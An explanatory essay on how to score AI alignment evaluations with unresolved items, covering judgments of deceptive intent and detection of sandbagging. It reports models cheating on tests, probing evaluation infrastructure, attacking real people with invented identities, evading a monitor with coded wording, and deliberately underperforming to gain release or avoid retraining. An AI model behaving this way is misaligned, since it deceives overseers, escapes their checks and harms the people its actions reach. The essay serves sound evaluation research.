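# Scoring alignment evaluations when some test items cannot be resolved

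## What an unresolved test item is and four ways to score it

AI companies, and some governments and independent organisations, test advanced AI models for signs that they could cause serious harm. These tests are called evaluations, and their results inform decisions about whether to keep training a model, whether to release it and what safeguards to apply. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) divided them into two kinds in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, manipulating people or helping someone obtain a weapon. An alignment evaluation measures what a model is inclined to do with its abilities. The British government's AI Security Institute, AISI (2026), defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including staying within its limits.

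A good result on one kind of evaluation does not substitute for a good result on the other. *VirtualCrime* (2026), which studies how language models behave as criminals in a simulated setting, describes two models of similar capability with rates of what it calls over-harm of 18.3% and 5.0%. Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if it has the abilities to cause extreme harm, assuming somebody misuses it or it is misaligned. Releasing such a model calls for very strong evidence from alignment evaluations.

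AISI's cybersecurity tests, described in its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, are a typical capability evaluation. The model has to find a "flag", a sequence of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer environment, by hacking, for example by taking a compiled program apart or exploiting a security hole. Rules set out what is in scope, and the model succeeds if it finds the flag within them.

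Alignment evaluations look less like exams. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage research on AI safety. Each model worked as an assistant inside a simulated AI company, on tasks such as generating training data or choosing a monitoring system. A second language model played the human user and simulated the results of the assistant's commands. The researchers varied the goal of the research, the method, whether the model being modified was the tested model itself, and whether the tested model worked alone. Every scenario gave it an opportunity to do the job badly on purpose. Each run produces only a transcript, with nothing like a flag to settle the result, so someone has to decide whether any poor work was sabotage.

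### From transcripts to a score

AISI also publishes Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations. According to AISI, an Inspect evaluation has a dataset of samples, each with an input and a target (the ideal answer, or guidance for marking); a solver, which gets an answer out of the model; and a scorer, which marks the answer. An *item* is one unit that receives a verdict, such as a question, an attempt at a task, or a transcript. The verdict might be "correct" or "incorrect", or "honest" or "deceptive". The scorer can be code that compares two pieces of text, a person, or a *judge*, which is a language model that gives verdicts on another model's output.

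The score is usually a fraction. AISI's *Scoring Metrics* defines accuracy as the proportion of total answers that are correct. Similarly, a rate of bad behaviour is the number of bad verdicts divided by the number of items that count. In AISI's study of cheating, for example, a judge flagged attempts to cheat in 67 of 475 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which the news site The Decoder gives as 14.1%. The judge's verdicts can differ from the *ground truth*, which is the correct verdict on an item, whether or not anyone can determine it. AISI warns that its judge may have missed some cheating, so the true number could well be higher.

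Evaluators have some freedom in choosing the denominator of an accuracy score. AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example in which four answers go to the scorer. It marks one correct and one incorrect, the scoring code crashes on the third, and on the fourth the judge writes something from which Inspect cannot extract a grade. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2 because only two answers have verdicts. But an evaluator can also set Inspect to score whatever the model had produced when a run failed. With that setting, if the crash had happened while the model was still working and its unfinished output had been marked incorrect, the accuracy would be 1/3. The setting can make sense because, as AISI's *Handling Errors* mentions, in some evaluations a crash by a tool-using agent is a meaningful outcome, often a failure.

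Inspect treats failures by the model differently from failures by the scorer. By default, it scores a blank answer or a refusal as zero and keeps the item in the denominator. Its text-matching scorers do the same when an answer isn't in the requested format.

*Coverage* is the share of items with a verdict, which is one half in AISI's four-answer example. It is easy to overstate when evaluators run each item more than once, as they often do. If one of two runs is correct and the other has no verdict, Inspect's default averaging gives the item full marks and adds nothing to the count of unscored samples. Only the records of the individual runs show that a verdict is missing.

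### Why an item stays unresolved

An *unresolved item* is a test item for which the evaluator has no verdict it can justify. Items go unresolved for quite different reasons, and some are more likely than others to eventually get a verdict.

The most ordinary cause is a scoring failure, such as a judge's reply that contained no grade, a dropped connection, or a bug in the scoring code. If the transcript is intact, a second judge or a human reader can often supply the verdict. An automatic retry doesn't always solve the problem, because a retry in Inspect can rerun the whole item, including the model's own work, and so produce a verdict on a new transcript while leaving the original unscored.

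Sometimes the item itself is broken. A mathematics question may have a reference answer that the scoring program cannot read, or a task may have no solution. An item that is broken for one purpose can still be useful for another. AISI once accidentally misconfigured a cyber task so that no model could solve it. Failing it was no evidence about hacking ability, but the run was very informative about conduct, because the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert.

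In other cases the item and the instrument are both sound and a correct verdict exists, but it depends on a fact the evaluator cannot observe, such as what the model intended. In the sabotage study by Souly and colleagues, the judge flagged a small share of runs. People then read a subset of the flagged transcripts and found a false alarm every time, mostly because the model had given a reasonable justification for doing something less than ideal. The researchers' best guess was that the models had very occasionally misunderstood the scenario. They could not completely rule out attempted sabotage, but they were confident enough to report that they had found none. A stricter evaluator might have listed those runs as unresolved. The number of unresolved items depends on how much doubt the evaluator accepts in a verdict, which is partly a choice. It also depends on how the verdict is worded.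 AISI applies the label "cheating" to actions outside a task's scope or rules, without necessarily implying deceptive intent, so it does not have to settle the intent behind each one.

The hidden fact may also be a belief. In July 2026 AISI discovered that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI's *Incident Report* said the institute could not yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed the situation was a fictional test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reported experiments with simulated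 replicas of the evaluation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Anyone deciding whether to mark one of these transcripts as "knowingly harmed a real person" would have evidence on both sides.

The unresolved fact may also be whether a model has an ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). A model that finds the flag in a hacking test without breaking the rules has shown competence. A model that fails may lack the ability, but the evaluator may also have used prompts, tools or training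 that didn't bring out its full ability, which is called weak elicitation. The model may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and called for efficient ways to infer abilities that are rare or suppressed.

Finally, an item is *indeterminate* if it has no single correct verdict, so more evidence would not resolve it. Souly and colleagues encountered this when measuring evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. The language model running their scenarios could rewind a conversation and retry from an earlier point, and often did so after the tested model had refused or had remarked that the situation looked like a test. If the tested model makes such a remark the first time but not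 the second, both versions are recorded, but it was never specified which one the question was about. It is therefore unclear whether the item as a whole should count as showing evaluation awareness. The researchers reported three figures: one for the last branch of the conversation, one for any branch, and an average over all branches.

Questions about intent may sometimes be like this too. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that calling a model strategically deceptive requires claims about its beliefs and goals that are difficult at best and "possibly underdetermined" at worst. An evaluator reading a puzzling transcript may therefore not know whether the model's intent is hidden or whether there is no fact about it.

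### Four treatments of the same results

Whatever the cause, an evaluator must decide how to handle unresolved items before reporting a result. *Exclusion* means computing the score from the resolved items alone, as Inspect did with the two answers that had no verdict. *Imputation* means assigning each unresolved item a verdict using a fixed rule ("count them all as failures"), a statistical model or a judge. *Bounds* are the lowest and highest scores compatible with the data and the evaluator's assumptions, so the result is a range. *Abstention* means deliberately declining to give a verdict. A scorer can abstain on one item, and an evaluator can abstain from calling the whole test a pass or a fail.

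In practice these treatments overlap. When a scorer abstains on an item, someone still has to decide how that item affects the score. By default, Inspect follows abstention with exclusion, leaving any item that the scorer returns as "unscored" out of the average.

An invented example shows how much the choice of scoring method can matter. An evaluator runs a model through 200 scenarios, each with an opportunity to deceive a user. The evaluator judges 10 of the transcripts deceptive and 150 honest. The other 40 are unresolved, perhaps because the model gave the user a false figure and the transcript doesn't show whether it knew the figure was false. The model passes if its deception rate is below 10%.

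| What happens to the 40 unresolved transcripts | Calculation | Deception rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator leaves them out | 10 / 160 | 6.25% | Pass |
| The evaluator counts them all as honest | 10 / 200 | 5% | Pass |
| The evaluator counts them all as deceptive | (10 + 40) / 200 | 25% | Fail |

The model's behaviour and the 160 verdicts that the evaluator is sure of are the same in every row. Only the scoring rule changes, and it decides whether the model passes. An evaluator who assumes nothing about the 40 unresolved transcripts would report bounds of 5% and 25%, with the pass mark between them. An evaluator who abstains on the whole test would report 80% coverage and neither a pass nor a fail.

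A small number of deceptive transcripts among the 40 could change the result. If each of the 40 has a ground truth and 9 are deceptive, the rate over all 200 scenarios is 9.5% and the model passes. If 10 are deceptive, the rate is exactly 10% and the model fails.

Real results can vary more than this. The independent evaluator METR (2026) estimated how long a software task, measured in human working time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

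## Checking whether a question about intent has a right answer

An evaluator needs to know which unresolved items have an answer before choosing among exclusion, imputation, bounds and abstention. Some items have a *hidden* answer. For example, the model either knew that a figure it gave was false or didn't, but the transcript doesn't show which. Other items are *indeterminate*, meaning that there is no fact that would settle the answer.

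Statisticians who work on missing data normally assume that every missing value is a real value that nobody recorded. A person who skips the income question on a survey still has an income. The same assumption carries over to the invented deception test with its 200 transcripts. Let Yᵢ be 1 if the model deceived the user in transcript *i* and 0 if it did not. The deception rate is then

(Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y₂₀₀) / 200.

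The evaluator knows 160 of these 200 values. Exclusion, imputation and bounds are ways of handling the other 40, and they make sense only if those 40 values exist. If 15 of them don't, the sum is undefined, so there is no true rate that could lie between 5% and 25%. A longer investigation won't resolve those 15.

### Why intent is hard to label

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote about deception detectors, methods that would flag deceptive intent in a model, perhaps by reading its internal activity. Testing a detector requires examples that people can confidently label as honest or deceptive, and an evaluator marking transcripts needs the same labels. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. Mistakes and hallucinations don't count, so the label depends on what the model believed and wanted. They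 describe three ways this labeling can go wrong.

Apparent deception may be a conditioned response. In an experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, one copy of a model summarised loan applications and a second copy read each summary and made the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised explicit mentions of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have been planning to conceal its reasons, or it may just have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, because the training environment was so narrow, but they think telling for certain would take further investigation. They compare the model to a dog that whines as if it needs the toilet and then plays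 in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. Researchers can run similar tests on a language model by changing what it is led to believe and checking whether its behaviour changes.

The second difficulty is roleplay. Models have historically been reluctant to lie in their ordinary persona, so researchers often put them in a story that encourages lying. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark of honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. The agent knows of an incident that nobody else has noticed, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, and its reply was full of stage directions about its own rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would label this reply dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt.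 Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed any of the story. When they asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to turn up in real use, the larger and newer models mostly found them unconvincing. When asked who had probably written the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often guessed an AI safety researcher. But Smith and colleagues acknowledge that asking the question is itself suggestive, so it is still unclear what the model thought it was doing when it wrote the reply.

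A prompt can also change what a model believes, which turns an apparent lie into an honest error. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its standing instructions that it was Qwen, a different AI model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. When Gemini was playing characters from MASK, by contrast, telling it that it could stop roleplaying almost always got it to describe itself as Gemini again. They conclude that the Qwen prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity. They argue that Gemini was not just following instructions, because telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because an instruction to pretend also tells the model that the claim is untrue, so a model that was only following instructions might well drop it sooner.

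In each of these cases, the answer might be hidden or might not exist, depending partly on what a belief is. Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps predict what it does. Knowing any two of a system's beliefs, desires and actions helps to work out the third. We can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions, because we can usually assume that it wants things like food or safety. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are in doubt. In a plain conversation, the model's only actions are its statements, so there is no separate behavior to check them against.

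On this view, if several sets of beliefs and goals predict the same behaviour in every situation anyone cares about, there may be no truth about which set the model has. People are sometimes like this too. Someone who says "I left my keycard at home" may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Other philosophers hold that a belief requires some internal structure that represents it. An evaluator who agrees with them could treat the same transcript as having a hidden answer and look for it inside the model.

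As a rough check, the evaluator can ask whether two readings of a transcript predict different behaviour in some experiment that somebody could run. If they do, the verdict is hidden. If nobody can think of such an experiment, the item may be indeterminate, or nobody may have thought of the right experiment yet.

### Workarounds that still depend on beliefs

Labels are easier to assign if the question is only whether the model said something it believed to be false, regardless of why. Models do this far more often than they deceive strategically, and a model's belief about a simple fact is often easy to establish by asking it several times in different words. But a detector of known falsehoods seems likely to miss some strategic deception, because a model can mislead people with selective emphasis. The loan model could have done so without a single false statement. Smith and colleagues therefore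 seem to go too far in suggesting that such a detector would catch every case because deceiving requires the ability to say false things knowingly.

The three difficulties arise here too, in a different form. A wrong answer may be an honest mistake, for example about an event after the model's training data ends. It is unclear whether a line of dialogue in a roleplay counts as a falsehood. And the model may believe something in one context that it doesn't believe in another. Asking the model again is least reliable when it is keeping up a lie, because it may lie in the follow-up as well.

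A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, sometimes settles whether the model intended to deceive. If the model writes out a plan to mislead the user, Smith and colleagues regard the label "deceptive" as generally unambiguous, and they considered such labels sound for the models of 2025. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence of honesty, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the answer. An evaluator who marks every transcript without a stated plan as honest will miss any deception the model didn't write down. Smith and colleagues expect this problem to grow if models learn to do more reasoning without writing it out, or to write it in a form that a monitor can't read.

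Researchers can also train a model specifically so that they know the right label in advance. Smith and colleagues became less hopeful about this approach during their project. Ordinary fine-tuning changes what a model does but may not change its beliefs, so a model trained to lie may only have acquired a reflex. Another technique tries to make the model believe a false claim by training it on invented documents in which the claim is true. This sometimes fails, especially when the claim is implausible, and researchers have to check whether it worked using the same uncertain methods they would use on any other model. Training the model to hide the belief makes it more like a serious deceiver but also makes it harder to confirm that the model holds the belief. Smith and colleagues see some promise in beliefs that affect behaviour in other ways. For example, a model can be trained to believe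 that its user is a woman and to avoid saying so, while the belief still shows in how it answers.

The remaining cases are those where a model does real work with tools and its actions can contradict its words. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about studying these, and AISI's runs with Mythos 5 support that optimism because the model's attacks contradicted what it said when researchers asked about them. Such a contradiction is better evidence than anything in the White House scene. But realistic settings also allow more innocent explanations, and much of what looks like deception there may be a habit that training happened to reward.

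Smith and colleagues think all of these approaches are useful but none is enough alone. They don't regard the problem as hopeless, since biologists have documented sophisticated social deception in primates and crows. An evaluator can use these approaches to resolve some transcripts, but others will usually remain unresolved.

### Letting raters give more than one verdict

Evaluators usually handle unresolved items by making someone choose an answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what goes wrong when evaluators do this to check an LLM judge, in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. Normally, several people rate each item, the most common rating becomes the item's "gold label", and the evaluator picks the judge that agrees with the gold labels most often. This works if each item has one correct rating. An earlier workshop paper, *A Framework for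 Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, gives two reasons why an item may not have one. The instruction may lack context, or it may rely on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". "Deceptive" is arguably another.

Guerdan and colleagues compare two ways of asking for a rating. In *forced choice*, the rater selects exactly one option, while in *response set* elicitation, the rater selects every reasonable option. If the options are "deceptive" and "honest", a response set can contain either or both. Guerdan and colleagues call a task underspecified when it has more possible response sets than options, as in this example, which has three response sets and two options. Adding the option "could be either", and telling raters to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable, makes the task fully specified.

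Forced choice throws away information. Suppose a share *a* of raters finds only "deceptive" reasonable and a share *b* finds both verdicts reasonable. When forced to choose, raters in the second group pick "deceptive" with probability *f*. The share of all raters who answer "deceptive" is then

*a* + *f* × *b*.

If half the raters answer "deceptive", they may disagree about the transcript, with half accepting only that verdict and half accepting only the other (*a* = 0.5, *b* = 0). Or they may all agree that both verdicts are reasonable and pick at random (*b* = 1, *f* = 0.5). Guerdan and colleagues prove that if the task is underspecified, forced-choice answers alone are not enough to distinguish such cases, even when raters never make mistakes.

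The judge has its own *f*, which may differ from the human one. Suppose people who see both readings of a transcript tend to give the model the benefit of the doubt, while a judge that sees the same two readings tends to accuse it. The judge understands the transcript as people do but gives the opposite verdict, so it scores badly on agreement with them. A worse judge that leans the same way as people scores better. In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that agreement with gold labels was an unreliable guide to judge quality when people and judges leaned in opposite directions.

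They then tested the idea on Civil Comments, a dataset of comments that people had rated for toxicity, with five commercial language models as judges. The human ratings were forced choices between "very toxic", "toxic" and a merged category of "not toxic" and "hard to say". Nobody had collected response sets, so the researchers assumed a probability, β, that a rater who chose the merged category would also have accepted "toxic" as reasonable. They varied β from 0 to 0.4 and compared each judge's decisions to allow or block a comment with the decisions the human response sets would imply, using a cutoff of 50% acceptance.

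With β at 0.2 or below, the usual validation picked Claude Sonnet 3.5, the judge that did best on these decisions. At 0.3 it still picked Sonnet, but Sonnet matched the human decisions 55% of the time, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. That is about a third worse, in line with the 34% that Guerdan and colleagues give as their main result. At 0.4 the gap was wider, at 42% against 100%.

These numbers depend heavily on β, which is assumed. At β = 0.4, a comment reaches the 50% cutoff if one rater in six chose "toxic" and the other five chose the merged category (1/6 + 0.4 × 5/6 = 1/2). Using response sets didn't guarantee a good choice of judge either. At β = 0, validating judges by their average squared error against the response sets picked Mistral Small, which matched only 6% of the human decisions, while Sonnet matched 61%. Guerdan and colleagues' NeurIPS version, retitled *Validating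 LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, used a broader set of experiments, with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In those experiments, the usual validation picked judges up to 31% worse than those picked using response sets.

For questions about intent, a response set also cannot show why a rater accepts both verdicts. The item may be indeterminate, because "deceptive" has no settled meaning in the case at hand, or hidden, because the transcript leaves out a fact that would decide it. Both verdicts are reasonable in either case, so the response set is the same. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to ask the rater something else, such as what further evidence would settle the question.

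### How the 40 transcripts might split

Suppose that the model gave the user a false figure in all 40 unresolved transcripts of the invented example, and that the evaluator classes 25 of them as hidden. In these 25, the model was speaking as itself, and whether it knew the right figure is a factual question that experiments could help to answer. The evaluator could ask for the figure in a neutral conversation, in several wordings, and could also look at the scores that the model gave to each possible next word. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that language models often choose their words partly at random, so a model can strongly favour the true answer and still produce a false one.

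In the other 15, the scenario cast the model as a salesman, and the reply reads partly like a sales pitch and partly like fiction. Raters accept both verdicts, and no follow-up experiment that the evaluator can devise would favour one over the other. The evaluator classes these as indeterminate and has to choose a rule for scoring them. Each rule still leaves a range of possible scores, because the 25 hidden transcripts could all be honest or all be deceptive.

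| Rule for the 15 indeterminate transcripts | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Result with a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out of the test | 10 / 185 = 5.4% | 35 / 185 = 18.9% | Undecided |
| Count a transcript as deceptive only if that is the sole reasonable verdict | 10 / 200 = 5% | 35 / 200 = 17.5% | Undecided |
| Count a transcript as deceptive if that is one of the reasonable verdicts | 25 / 200 = 12.5% | 50 / 200 = 25% | Fail |

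The model fails under the last rule whatever the hidden transcripts contain. Suppose the evaluator investigates all 25 and finds that 5 were deceptive. The rates become 8.1%, 7.5% and 15%, so the model passes under the first two rules and fails under the third. The result still depends on the rule, even though no uncertainty about the facts remains.

The rule is therefore a policy decision, and Guerdan and colleagues describe their toxicity cutoff the same way. A cautious evaluator might fail any model whose conduct can reasonably be called deceptive. One who wants to know how often the model clearly deceives people would prefer the second rule. It would be a mistake to give each of the 15 a 50% probability of being deceptive and add 7.5 to the count, because nothing about these transcripts is true with that probability. That method might suit hidden items on which the evidence is evenly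 balanced.

### Judging behaviour and ignoring intent

Much of this difficulty goes away if the evaluator stops asking about intent. Shkolnikov discusses Park and colleagues' behavioural definition of AI deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals of its own. Smith and colleagues also consider scoring behaviour alone, for instance by recording whether a model's statement is false, whatever the model believes. They think this could be a promising practical approach, though they wouldn't call it detecting deception.

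For many purposes, it is enough to score whether the model gave the user a false figure. A user who acts on a false figure is harmed whether or not the model knew it was false, and a company deciding whether to let a model advise customers may not care about the difference. In the example, this method would give a verdict on all 40 unresolved transcripts, including the salesman ones. If those 40 and the 10 deceptive transcripts all contained false figures and the 150 honest ones did not, the rate would be 50/200, or 25%. But this rate includes honest mistakes, and the 10% limit was set for deception.

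The behavioural definition leaves out the reason for the behaviour. Shkolnikov imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it will trade and not admit it. Someone who judges only what happened could then call the system deceitful, although it never chooses a false report because of its effect on anyone. The word "systematic" in Park and colleagues' definition arguably excludes this system, but a judge can't tell from a single transcript whether the behaviour is systematic.

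The reason a model says something false matters for predicting what it will do next. In Smith and colleagues' example of flattery, developers can measure how often a model flatters its users and adjust its training without deciding whether it meant to mislead them. But a model that deceives strategically and recognises tests may behave well during the measurement and differently after release. Two models with the same rate of false statements could therefore pose quite different risks.

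Repeated tests can answer at least some questions that sound like questions about intent. Shkolnikov suggests comparing two lies about insider trading. Denying a real trade protects the model's gains, while admitting to a trade that never happened gains it nothing. If the model favours a false answer only when the falsehood benefits it, that is evidence that the advantage of misleading someone influences its choice. In experiments on two families of openly available models, Shkolnikov found that some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without the proposed mechanism. In other experiments, what the recipient knew did affect the model's preference for a misleading answer. But this evidence comes from a pattern across many runs, so an evaluator could establish that a model tends to lie when lying benefits it and still have no verdict on a particular transcript.

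## Scoring failures that may be deliberate

Capability tests also raise questions about intent, mostly when the model fails. A model that passes an item without guessing or breaking the rules has shown that it can do the task. If it fails, the item remains unresolved, because the cause may be inability, weak elicitation or sandbagging.

Suppose that a model attempts 100 tasks and legitimately solves 30. It must be able to solve those 30, but it may be able to solve all 100, since any of its failures could be deliberate. The ordinary score of 30% is the lowest ability consistent with the results, because it counts every failure as inability. Excluding the failures as unresolved doesn't help, because that leaves 30 successes out of 30 and a score of 100%.

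A failed test can be misleading even when nobody suspects the model of failing on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions that surround a model, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt. Barnett and Thiergart concluded that tests can put a lower limit on ability but not an upper one. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls this a commonplace by now. Barnett and Thiergart allow a partial exception for misuse, where only the abilities that people can draw out matter, so an evaluator who is better at elicitation than any attacker could set a useful upper limit. A misaligned model acting on its own, however, might use abilities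 that no evaluator had drawn out.

A model may sandbag, or underperform on purpose. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2025) formally defines sandbagging for AI capability tests and shows that prompts can make language models underperform specifically on dangerous-capability tests. A model that wanted to be released or to avoid retraining could have a reason to do this unprompted. A model could also hold back on safety work, such as looking for security holes in code. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) treats this as a separate problem because the people overseeing such work usually have no ground truth to check it against, so they may not know that the model missed anything.

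Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses likelihood ratios to compare the strength of evidence from a success and a failure. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the model is capable divided by its probability if the model is not. If a procedure wrongly reports success 1% of the time, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by about 100. A failure barely changes the odds if even a capable model would rarely have succeeded.

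Better elicitation makes a failure more informative. In one of Kaur's examples, a procedure draws harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If it draws out no harmful output, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of their previous value. Repeating the procedure lowers the odds further only if the repetitions are roughly independent. They aren't independent if the model has recognised the test and decided to fail every time, because a hundred failures may then all come from that one decision.

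### Five models and two teams

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can tell sandbagging from inability. The researchers, from AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI, split into a red team and a blue team of three or four people each, with a referee. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered general reasoning, programming, hacking, graduate-level science and noughts and crosses.

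The experiment needed models with known hidden abilities, so the red team used password-locking, which trains a model to underperform unless its input contains a particular trigger, the password. A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one test. A benign model could not score more than 5 points below the model it was built from. The red team could also train harmless odd habits into any of the models to provoke false alarms.

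To win, the blue team had to assign each sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each benign model at most 50%. It also had to support every accusation with evidence that scored at least 4 out of 7 for legibility. In a trial game with simpler models, the team caught one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms.

The final game had two phases with the same five models. In the first, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers used to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Nobody told the blue team its first-phase results before the second phase.

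| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling all five benign would have classified three correctly. The stated probabilities were probably exaggerated because the rules rewarded confidence, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge.

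Even the correct verdict on Oak in phase one was partly luck. The blue team gave a 92% probability that Oak was sandbagging in general reasoning, where it wasn't hiding anything by the game's definition, and 75% in hacking, where it was. The verdict on Cedar was worse, since the blue team named it the only model fit to deploy. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural.

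The benign models often seemed to be failing on purpose. An AI agent that the blue team used to read transcripts flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science test as suspicious, because a score so close to half might be deliberate. Yew was a copy of the blue team's trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected the larger model to do better, so it treated Yew's ordinary mistakes as suspicious. Prompting didn't separate the benign models from the deliberately failing ones either, because benign models sometimes improved after apparently irrelevant prompts.

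Probes did better. They gave Cedar elevated deception scores across many tests, but Baobab's double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Later work gives that caution some support. According to the overview in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), probe results vary between models and transfer poorly from one type of deception to another.

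Training on a single demonstration changed the verdict on Cedar. For each test, the blue team took one transcript in which a stronger model solved a task correctly, and trained the suspect model on it repeatedly. Cedar's scores rose above the level that its password unlocked. The blue team ran out of time to do this for Oak on the hacking test. It had trained Oak only on other tasks, which made no difference to Oak's hacking, so the team became less suspicious of Oak. After the game, the researchers found that training on one hacking demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

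The same training also improved some models that were not underperforming on purpose. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, so the blue team kept accusing it. The trusted reference model gained 10 points on one set of reasoning tasks. On noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the demonstrated moves.

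Taylor and colleagues list several limits of their study. The red team trained the sandbagging in directly, so the models never had to reason about whether to hold back, and reading their reasoning could not expose them. A model that sandbags for its own reasons might be easier to catch because its reasoning could reveal the sandbagging, or harder to catch if it adapts. Both sandbagging models came from the same original model, and all the tests had clear right answers. One blue team and ten models across the trial and final games are too few to estimate how often a method would work. The researchers also tried some methods only after they knew which models were sandbagging, so promising results from those methods are weak evidence that they would work in a blind audit.

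### Looking for sandbagging in the scores alone

Outside evaluators often can't train a model or examine its internal activity, so a test that used only its answers would be valuable. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) borrows one from psychologists who look for people faking symptoms. Someone who knows nothing gets about 10% of ten-option multiple-choice questions right by guessing, so someone who scores far lower probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

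Cacioli told three small models to underperform on 500 questions in each of four subjects. The lowest score among the 12 combinations of model and subject was 15.6%, so none fell below 10%. Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, underperformed by favouring options in the middle of the list, whatever the question. On physics questions where one of those options was correct, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose by about 33 points. Cacioli suggests looking for such shifts in answer patterns, and *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) follows this up. The result may not hold for larger models, which might be better at avoiding correct answers on purpose.

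In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) started with a theoretical model, a bandit problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards. A misaligned agent takes 50 tests, and its danger score on each, between 0 and 90, is also its reward. If its running total reaches a threshold, the evaluators withdraw it and it loses the reward it has accumulated. If the total stays below the threshold, they release the agent and it can act as it likes for a further T′ steps.

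The agent has five actions, with average scores ranging from 2.4 for the safest to 78.4 for the most dangerous. Dyer and colleagues calculated its best strategy and found that it sometimes chooses safer actions over the most dangerous one. With a lenient threshold of 1,000, the agent takes the most dangerous action for roughly five to ten tests and then mixes in safer ones. It takes the safest action sooner and more often when the threshold is 200.

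Their statistical test compares this strategy with incompetence, which they represent as always taking the safest action. For a sequence of scores **r**, it uses the ratio

P(**r** if the model is incompetent) / P(**r** if the model is sandbagging).

The evaluator starts by assuming that the model is sandbagging and drops that assumption only if the ratio is above a chosen cutoff. The error rate the evaluator fixes in advance is therefore the chance of clearing a sandbagging model. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test of these two hypotheses with the same error rate is more likely to clear an incompetent model.

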